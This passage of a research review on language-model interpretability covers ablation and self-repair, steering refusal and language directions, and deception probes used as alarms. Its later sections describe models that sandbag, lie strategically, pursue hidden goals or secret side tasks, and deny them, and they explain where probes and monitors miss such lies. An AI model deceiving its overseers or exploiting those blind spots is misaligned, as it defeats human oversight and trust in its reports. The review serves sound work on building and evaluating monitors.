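In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran this kind of test on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to several levels between their normal activity and their activity for the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of 81 later units. The contributions of 68 units rose or fell reliably with the level. Straight lines fitted at three levels predicted the contributions at two others fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model).

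Of the 68 units, 52 opposed the main neurons. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights and conclude that ablation only releases opposition that was already there. Many of the counterweights opposed the correct verdict in the intact model, which a dormant backup would not do. The evidence comes from one task and one token position, and the team had chosen units linked to words such as "true" and "false". They found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name task, so at least some of the well-known backup heads there may also be counterweights.

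### A network that does not learn

The monkeys recovered over hundreds of trials, which suggests that their brains were learning. The models in these experiments have fixed weights, so any compensation happens within a single pass, and the network is the same for the 500th prompt as for the first. Watching for an effect that fades, as Jeurissen and colleagues did, would therefore not reveal self-repair in a model. (There are exceptions. A model writing a long reply also reads its own earlier words and can correct itself from token to token, and further training would let it adapt much as an animal does.)

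Researchers can instead reveal self-repair by removing a component while holding selected later components at their values from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues held the backup heads fixed in this way, removing the main heads sharply reduced the correct name's lead.

### Removing the language direction

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) studied which language a model writes in, using seven models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each pair of languages, it took hidden states from sentences and their translations and found the principal component that best separated the two languages. Steering along this direction switched the output language in all four model families. In Qwen3.5-2B, it raised the share of Chinese characters from almost none to 0.994, while a random vector of the same length gave 0.027.

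Removing the direction had much less effect. When the same model was writing Chinese, the share of Chinese characters was 0.890, and it stayed close to that when Srivastav ablated the direction at an early or middle layer. Ablation had a strong effect only at the last layer, 24, where it cut the share to 0.176. Srivastav concludes that the direction is one causally useful part of a broader representation of language.

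The weak effect at earlier layers could be due to self-repair, with later layers working out the language again from other tokens. But there are simpler possible explanations. The direction was only one of 150 components, and others may also distinguish the languages. The ablation was also a smaller change than the steering. It moved the hidden state to the midpoint between the two languages, which is on average half the distance between them. The steering that cut the share of Chinese from 0.890 to 0.003 at layer 18 moved it by twice the distance between the languages, four times as far as the ablation.

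The strong effect at the last layer doesn't show that the direction held all the information about language either. Srivastav interprets the effect as the model falling back on English. If that is right, the same ablation would probably change very little in a model already writing English, and a researcher who tried only that case might conclude that the model did not use the direction.

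## Refusing for lack of knowledge

A language model that lacks a fact can refuse to answer or invent an answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked whether the hidden state just before the reply shows which will happen, and whether changing that state can turn an invented answer into a refusal. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, with comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

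### Old facts that the model gets wrong

Tests of missing knowledge often combine easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends. Models get most of the old ones right and most of the recent ones wrong, so a probe that seems to detect missing knowledge may only be detecting recent dates. Kazei therefore wrote a set of 784 questions that also includes obscure facts old enough to be in the training data. One asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. (Rod Steiger did, but Qwen confidently names someone else.)

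| Questions | Number | Correct | Invented | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, well known | 143 | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Older, obscure | 153 | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| Recent | 488 | 95 | 246 | 147 |

Qwen got two thirds of the obscure questions wrong but refused none of them. It refused only recent questions, nearly all of which name a year, so the date may have caused the refusals more than missing knowledge did.

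The labels are also rough. Qwen graded its own replies, and a stricter grader with web access counted 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers. One of those 38 was a claim that there was no Secretary of the Treasury as of January 2025.

### What a probe adds to the question

A hidden state contains information about the whole prompt, including any year in it. If the wording of a question predicts a refusal, a probe can score well without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. Kazei compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that had no access to the hidden state. These classifiers used the question's words or simple features such as its length and year, and some also used its subject and expected difficulty.

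A probe that predicted whether a question was recent was 98.2% accurate, but a classifier given only the question reached 95.2%.

Always guessing "invented" would correctly predict whether Qwen refused or invented an answer 73.2% of the time. The best classifier using only the question reached 82.0% and the probe reached 89.4%, so the hidden state added 7.4 percentage points. It added 9.6 points among recent questions alone, but only 2.4 points when predicting whether an answer would be correct.

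The margin for refusal versus invention was 16.3 points in Gemma. In Llama it was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test folds. But Llama refused 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly, so the question alone was almost enough to predict the outcome, and the probe could add little. On two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's refusal probe beat the question-only classifiers by 18 and 25 points.

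Qwen's margin is less certain than Gemma's. With the stricter grader's labels, the Qwen probe's lead over a classifier that used only the question's words fell from 7.7 points to 3.9. Small margins like this also tend to be overestimates, because Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four question-only classifiers.

### Three directions, one first word

Kazei tested three candidate refusal directions in Qwen. The first was the fitted probe. The second was a sparse autoencoder latent that was active on every refusal and raised the score of "as", the word that begins most of Qwen's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). The third was a vector Kazei optimised to make such opening words as likely as possible.

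The angles between these directions range from 50 to 81 degrees, yet a push along any of them made most invented answers begin like refusals. The table gives the share of 201 invented answers that did so, with the push measured relative to the average length of the hidden state:

| Direction | Push of 0.30 | Push of 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 35% | 92% |
| Latent | 91% | 100% |
| Optimised vector | 100% | 100% |

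The model's last step scores every possible first word and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose "As" trails the leading word by 3 points. If a vector raises "As" by 10 points per unit relative to the leading word, adding just over 0.3 units of it makes "As" the first word. A vector that raises "As" by 4 points per unit has the same effect at just over 0.75 units, whatever else the two vectors contain.

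As with truthfulness and sentiment, a probe's accuracy did not predict this effect. Kazei fitted another probe to the hidden state at the exact point of the push. It separated refusals from invented answers about as well as the original (88.9% against 89.4%), but pushing along its direction changed the first word in only 41% of cases, compared with 92% for the original.

### A refusal opening is not a refusal

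Qwen often began as if to refuse, then answered anyway. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, it originally named Luis Llosa instead of Jacques Audiard. After a push along the probe direction, it began "As of 2024" and then gave another wrong name, Miguel Ángel Martínez.

In a test on 30 invented answers, only about a third became full refusals:

| Method | Full refusals |
|---|---|
| Push along the probe | 30% |
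| Push along the latent | 27–30% |
| Push along the optimised vector | 30% |
| Forcing "As" as the first word | 37% |
| Forcing "No" as the first word | 27% |

Kazei supplied the first word and let the model continue, without editing the hidden state. Thirty answers are too few to show that the methods are equally effective, since 9 refusals out of 30 are compatible with a true refusal rate from about 15% to 49%.

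In Qwen, however, the design almost guarantees the agreement. Kazei added the vector at the last token of the prompt, after the last of the model's 28 layers, when the only step left was scoring the first word. Later words draw on earlier tokens through attention, but attention uses the states that enter each layer, and no layer comes after the vector, so it can affect the rest of the reply only through the first word. Since the model always picked the highest-scoring word, the reply should be the same whether the vector produced "As" or "As" was forced.

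So Kazei steered Qwen's choice of a first word, not a decision to refuse. That word makes refusal more likely but is not enough to produce it. When Qwen refused without steering, it began with the same kind of words and completed the refusal, so those questions must differ from the others in some further way that steering did not reproduce. The difference could be an internal signal of missing knowledge, or just a property of the question, such as how recent it is.

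Pushing away from refusal turned 23 of 30 refusals into invented answers. Five remained refusals and only two became correct, so Qwen had mostly been refusing questions it could not answer. The same push left 93 to 100% of correct answers intact, which suggests that the direction does not carry the facts themselves. But this is a weak test, because none of those answers began like a refusal, so making such openings less likely would change little. The push towards refusal is more informative. At its strongest, it made every correct answer begin like a refusal, but 53% of the replies still gave the right fact.

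The effect is more likely to extend beyond the first word in Gemma, because Kazei pushed at a middle layer and the later layers could respond. Pushes shorter than the hidden state turned 30 to 40% of invented answers into full refusals, compared with 3 to 20% for random pushes of the same length. A push about six times as long as the hidden state reached 87%. But an equally long push away from refusal also produced refusals in 40% of cases, so part of that effect came from the size of the push. The forced-opening control covered only Qwen, so it is unclear how much of Gemma's result depends on its first word.

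### Uncertain and confident errors

Some invented answers are easier to turn into refusals than others. Sadeghi and Becker gave their three models 4,000 PopQA questions and allowed them to reply "I don't know". For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and five random samples. If none of the six was correct, they called a wrong answer uncertain when at most two samples repeated it and confident when at least four did.

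They then computed a difference in means between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. The table shows how many percentage points a push along this "unknown" direction added to the rate of abstention, meaning replies such as "I don't know":

| Original answer | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain error, random push | +7 | +9 | +1 |
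| Confident error | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The random push had the same side effect on unrelated text. It also changed uncertain errors more than confident ones, and the gap grew when Sadeghi and Becker pushed harder. Uncertain answers therefore change fairly easily under any disturbance, and the "unknown" direction differs from a random one mainly in producing more abstentions with the same side effect.

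The direction could produce this pattern without representing uncertainty. Suppose a model abstains whenever "I don't know" scores higher than its best answer, and that "I don't know" trails by 1 point on uncertain errors and by 5 on confident ones. Adding 2 points to the score of "I don't know" would turn every uncertain error into an abstention and leave every confident one unchanged. Correct answers were about as hard to change as confident errors, which suggests that the effect depends on how firmly the model favours an answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.

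The name "unknown" may also overstate what the direction represents. The model abstained on 68 to 92% of the questions with no correct answer, so the direction mostly separates questions the model would decline from those it could answer. And when the whole refusal is "I don't know", pushing the model towards those words has the same result as pushing it towards the decision to refuse.

The kind of error also affects how well refusal training works. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training a LLaMA model to refuse questions where its invented answer did not come from associations with the subject. The model then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those where such associations had misled it. Training on the association-driven errors themselves raised the latter figure only to 33%, because the model's hidden states for these errors varied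 too much from subject to subject.

### Recognising a name

A model may answer confidently because it recognises a name, even if it lacks the fact it was asked for. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this recognition in Gemma 2. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

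The team used sparse autoencoders to find latents that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. One known-name latent responded to "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and one unknown-name latent responded to "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine". The team chose the latents that worked best across all four kinds of name, so no kind was held out to test them. But the unknown-name latents also tended to respond to songs released after the models' training data ended.

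Steering with the unknown-name latent made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question about unknown names, while steering with the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly. Ablating the unknown-name direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The team found these latents in the base model, before the training that teaches a chat model to refuse, so chat training seems to have used existing latents as an input to refusal. Strengthening the unknown-name latent also made later attention heads attend less to the name, including heads that normally retrieve facts about it. This may make the model less able to answer as well as more inclined to refuse.

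In 2025, Anthropic traced a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features similar to sparse autoencoder latents. When asked which sport the unknown Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and replies that it cannot find a definitive record. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this reply. Features that respond to almost any user question activate that group, so declining appears to be the default. For Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress this default and the model answers "Basketball". When Anthropic activated those features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

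The same mechanism may explain some confident errors. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. Suppressing these features eventually made the model refuse.

Anthropic warns that this explanation is incomplete. Its interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

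The default also seems to vary between models. Kazei found that Qwen attempted an answer by default and that the distinctive features appeared on refusals. No latent clearly marked invented answers, but the sparse autoencoder captured only about half the variance of the hidden states and could have missed one.

### Do missing knowledge and harm share a variable?

The clearest comparison so far comes from *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, which uses 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might include a request for a fictional person's phone number, a request for a real person's private number, and an answerable control for each. Subtracting the activations for each control from those for its refused counterpart gives a knowledge direction and a safety direction. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between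 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. Each direction has its own controls, so a shared set of harmless prompts cannot account for the similarity.

(The paper also reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common one. This adds no new evidence, because the common direction is the average of the two, and for a cosine of c the figure is always √((1 + c)/2). Even perpendicular directions would score 0.71.)

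In cross-context tests, probes fitted to safety refusals were 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, about as good as on new safety prompts. But probes fitted to knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals. This lower accuracy is weak evidence against a shared variable, because these probes may only detect that a person or thing does not exist.

The safety probe's success is also ambiguous. The study kept only sets in which all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls, so the probe may have detected the coming refusal or even its opening words. But the similarity between the two directions probably reflects more than a shared first word, because they were most alike a quarter to halfway through the network, while Kazei's refusal signal in Qwen was clearest at the last layer.

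Interventions also suggest a partial overlap between refusing for safety and refusing for lack of knowledge. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, models still refused about 30 to 50% of prompts in categories unrelated to safety, though most of these involved missing abilities or unclear requests. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the directions for unclear questions, missing knowledge and harm are partly shared.

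Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, built an abstention direction without harmful prompts by combining directions for missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and false premises. Adding this direction made three models abstain on 88 to 93% of ordinary trivia questions they had previously answered. The direction was only partly aligned with the safety direction, but steering against it also weakened safety refusal in all three models. Removing the part that overlapped with the safety direction reduced this effect in two of the models but did not eliminate it.

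When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama said there was no record of such a person if steered along the abstention direction, and that it could not provide information on that if steered along the safety direction. The first reply is false, because Cleopatra had children with both, but it counts as abstention, much like Qwen's reply about the Treasury Secretary. The abstention direction may partly be a tendency to deny the premise of a question.

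These results make two completely separate mechanisms unlikely. They do not show whether the shared part is a decision not to answer or a preference for certain words. Kazei also did not test whether the opening direction in Qwen affects safety refusals.

### An experiment that would tell

A researcher could separate a model's decision to refuse from its wording by changing the words that signal a refusal, much as Gao and colleagues reassigned the letters of multiple-choice answers. The model would begin each reply with a code word. For questions that test its knowledge, "blue" would mean that it declines and "green" that it will answer. For borderline requests that might be harmful, the two words would swap meanings. Both groups would need some prompts that the model declines and some that it answers.

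The researcher would compute a refusal direction from the knowledge questions alone, then use it on the borderline requests as both a probe and a push. The push would have to act at a middle layer, so that later layers could respond to it. The possible explanations predict different results:

| What the two kinds of refusal share | AUROC on borderline requests | Effect of the push on them |
|---|---|---|
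| A decision not to answer | Above 0.5 | More "green", so more refusals |
| Only the opening words | Below 0.5 | More "blue", so fewer refusals |
| Nothing | About 0.5 | No more than a random push |

The probe would also have to beat classifiers that use only the prompt, since a borderline request may contain words that predict refusal. The model would also have to follow the code reliably, which models as small as Kazei's may not be able to do.

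## Deception probes as alarms

A brain-computer interface can let a paralysed person steer a cursor by trying to move an arm. Electrodes record the firing of cells in the motor cortex, and a decoder converts the firing into cursor movement. The designers judge the decoder by how quickly and accurately the cursor reaches its targets, regardless of what the decoder's weights mean.

A developer could judge a deception probe in the same way, by whether it raises the alarm when a model deceives someone and stays quiet otherwise. That may not require deception to be one variable inside a language model, which nobody has shown it to be. But errors are harder to detect in a deception probe than in a brain-computer interface. An interface's designers calibrate the decoder by asking the user to aim at targets, so they know what the user intended. The user sees the cursor stray and corrects it, and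 if the recordings change overnight, the cursor visibly starts to miss. The developer of a deception probe often doesn't know which replies were deceptive, and a lie that the probe misses looks just like an honest answer.

### Honest and deceptive instructions

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplied the same factual statement as its reply in both cases, so that only the instruction differed between the two classes. The training data leave out the last five tokens of each statement. In an example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the recipe, the text stops at "The blue whale is the...", so the probe cannot learn whether the statement will turn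 out true.

The tests were much more complex. In one, a model playing a trading bot could trade on inside information and then had to explain the trade to its manager. In another, the model deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold meant to falsely flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, it reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies.

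That last figure depends on how one sets the threshold. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) could reproduce it only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the average score that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of all tokens exceed. Correcting this lowered the share caught on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

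The two thresholds can differ. Suppose that, of 100 ordinary replies, 98 have 200 low-scoring tokens each and two have ten high-scoring tokens each. The short replies make up 2% of the replies but only 0.1% of the tokens. A threshold that 1% of tokens exceed will therefore lie among the low scores, and both short replies will set off the alarm. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, because the probe's scores stay the same.

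### Other kinds of lying

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers six scenarios, including some in which models lie because of extra training. Cooney and colleagues report that probes of this kind did little better than guessing in many of these scenarios.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same method in Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets from Liars' Bench and the original tests. The average AUROC was 0.689. AUROC was 0.984 on a game where the prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset where the model was pressured to deny facts it could otherwise state correctly.

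The hidden states contained the information. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, although such probes can rely on quirks of a dataset. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of factual statements for only 2.5%. Choosing the best instruction for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.721, for the best single probe, to 0.797. The higher figure is optimistic because the team used the test results to choose the instructions. But when they generated new tests for 16 kinds of deception, the probe designed for each kind beat the general one in 12 cases.

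Probes did even worse on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. Their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 on prompted lies and 0.75 on trained ones, so its scores still ranked trained lies somewhat above honest answers. Its balanced accuracy fell much further, from 0.85 to 0.52, which made the threshold nearly useless. With 1% false alarms, a probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 catches only about 5% of lies.

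Training does not fully explain the failure, because the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, when the team only prompted a model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The probe seems to have missed this style of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it.

### What counts as a deceptive reply?

Some of these failures may be labeling errors. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning an attempt to achieve something by giving someone a false belief.

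One difficulty is that misleading behaviour can be a habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may do so without any strategy to deceive them.

Another is role-play. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test prompt in which a secret service agent has to answer the President's question about a security breach. The model lied, but it also described the agent's posture and gaze as a novelist would, so it may have been writing a liar's dialogue rather than trying to deceive the reader. A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under most questioning, but in prompts like the secret-agent one it nearly always dropped the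 role when told it could stop. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore be a sincere mistake.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected lies in 12 settings and compared each answer with what the model had said when asked neutrally. About 25% of the labels changed when another model reviewed the cases with full information.

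They then fine-tuned whole language models to detect lies, giving the detectors far more capacity than a linear probe. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. So the simplicity of linear probes cannot be the only problem. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that their detectors learned the surface form of each setting, because training on one kind of feigned inability helped with another but not with factual lies.

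Label errors also make low false-alarm rates hard to measure. If 1% of the replies labelled honest are really deceptive, a perfect probe will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Truth or the expected answer

Even correct labels can leave it unclear what a probe has learned. Natarajan and colleagues describe a model instructed to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The model truthfully answered a question about faulty software on the 737 MAX, but the general probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe may have responded to the model's departure from what its role called for.

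Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates this confusion in a game. The prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. The table shows the prescribed answer in each case:

| | To an ally | To a rival |
|---|---|---|
| The secret bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The secret bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the ally column, the prescribed answer always equals the truth. A researcher who fits a probe only on conversations with allies therefore uses the same labels, and gets the same probe, whether the aim is to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. With rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, so if the probe's AUROC for truth is 0.1 on those conversations, its AUROC for the prescribed answer must be 0.9.

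Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, but a probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The first probe's low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

A toy model illustrates the effect of the mixed data. Suppose the hidden state is (t, 2p), where t stands for the truth and p for the prescribed answer, and each is 0 or 1. The factor of 2 makes the prescribed answer's signal twice as strong as the truth's.

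With allies, t and p are equal, so the states are (1, 2) when the bit is 1 and (0, 0) when it is 0, and the difference in means is (1, 2). Applied to rivals, this probe gives a score of 1 when the bit is 1 and the state is (1, 0), but 4 when the bit is 0 and the state is (0, 2), so it ranks every case in the wrong order. With equal numbers of allies and rivals, the average state is (1, 1) when the bit is 1 and (0, 1) when it is 0. The difference is (1, 0), which reads only the truth because the prescribed answer has the same average for both values of the bit.

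Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals in place of allies, one probe scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The experiment is limited evidence about real monitors. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading the bit as copied from the prompt. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a mixed probe still reached 1.000, but only in deeper layers, and none of the models in that version lied reliably. Mixed training also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

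Other labels can coincide with deception. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector that uses only a numerical summary of the text. The detector had learned to recognise which model was writing, so it caught 89% of cases of deliberate underperformance when the test mixed several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model.

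### Probes that watch agents

The strongest results so far come from a much larger and more varied training set. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds. They avoided some of the labelling problems by targeting only statements that the model believes to be false. In most of the examples, the false statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the transcript alone is enough to label it.

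They tested the probes on AI agents with secret instructions to pursue a second task alongside the user's. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". On one set of tasks, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was much wider when false alarms were limited to 1%, as an alarm would require. At that limit, on the largest Qwen3.5 model, one probe caught more of the steps taken after the secret task had begun than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3, by 25 to 28 percentage points.

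However, Hollinsworth and colleagues set that threshold using the honest steps in the test itself, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of about 1% on that test. A developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the traffic. The researchers acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a steep trade-off between detection and false alarms. With a threshold calibrated on neutral turns, a probe for false statements caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at 2% false alarms but only 18.9% at 1%, despite an AUROC of 0.979. The runs came from Gemini agents, while the probe read the hidden states of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe must therefore have relied on signs of deception in the text, since it had no access to Gemini's own decision to deceive.

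Hollinsworth and colleagues also found a case where the probe mostly failed. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, while treating free users normally. The probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate when a business customer asked about this hidden goal, but it flagged only 2% of the denials when a free user asked.

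The probe may not be wrong here, since the persona the model adopts for free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. But an auditor who posed only as a free user would have learned nothing from the absence of an alarm, because the probe was equally likely to raise one whether or not the model had the goal.

Asking a model whether it lied can detect deception about as well as a probe. Across eight models with hidden goals, including this one, the team's main probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. Comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied gave a median of 0.913.

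### One deceptive reply in 1,000

Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, roughly what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first reported. Suppose also that one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 replies:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deceptive replies | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 honest replies | 999 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 9%. The probe is good, but honest replies are so common that 1% of them greatly outnumber the deceptive ones.

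Catching every deceptive reply would barely help, since still only 100 of 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 49%. For rare events, reducing false alarms helps a builder more than slightly raising the catch rate.

Agents make the problem worse because they take many steps. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the chances are independent, an honest task of 50 steps has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one. (False alarms probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower this figure.)

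Whether 9% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. An alarm would be a poor basis for shutting down customers' accounts but a reasonable one for choosing which replies to examine more closely. Kramár and colleagues built a system of this kind for cyber misuse. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low, and sends the rest to a larger language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of inputs gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide.

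In the example above, suppose a second detector confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. About 86 real alarms and 50 false ones remain, so 63% are real. The second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Natarajan and colleagues found that the general deception probe often flagged harmless fiction, and a second detector with the same weakness would confirm many of those false alarms.

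### What a builder has to show

A monitor's builder needs a cross-context test to check that the probe works in contexts it was not trained on. The test set should include honest replies that resemble deceptive ones, such as fiction, role-play and a spokesperson telling an awkward truth. It should also include cases where the intended label differs from its likely substitutes, as the truth differs from the prescribed answer with rivals. It is useful to compare the probe with classifiers that use only the text, and with simply asking the model "Did you lie?" If these do equally well, the probe's main advantage may be that it takes little compute.

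The builder also needs to choose the threshold on one set of data and report the catch rate and false-alarm rate on another. Showing that false alarms are rare takes many examples. If 3,000 independent honest replies produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). This bound applies only to traffic like the sample, so the builder has to repeat the check when the users or the model change.

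A report of those figures should also list the probe's known blind spots, by kind of deception and by persona. An average catch rate of 80% could mean that the probe catches 80% of each kind of lie, or that it catches every lie of four kinds and none of a fifth kind. A model that learned to use only the fifth kind would go undetected.

A deception probe can work as an alarm even if the model doesn't represent deception as a single variable. The probe can add up several separate signals, as the toy refusal decoder added harm and lack of clarity, or a builder can run several probes side by side. Natarajan and colleagues recommend deciding which kinds of deception matter most and building a probe for each. The probe also doesn't have to be useful for steering. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma along the direction that decoded the truth perfectly, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became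 truthful.

Smith and colleagues object that there is little reason to expect a detector to recognise new kinds of deception unless something consistent happens inside a model whenever it deceives. They compare deception to discovered attacks in chess, in which one piece moves aside to unmask an attack by another. A chess program may play these moves often without having an internal feature for them, because each one comes out of a separate search for the best move.

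Without evidence of a shared mechanism, a builder can claim the measured catch rate only for the kinds of deception in the tests. That can still justify using the alarm to send some replies for review, but a silent alarm isn't enough to claim that a model has no hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues consider such confident claims about a model's beliefs far beyond current detectors, though they think detectors could still be useful as one auditing tool among several.
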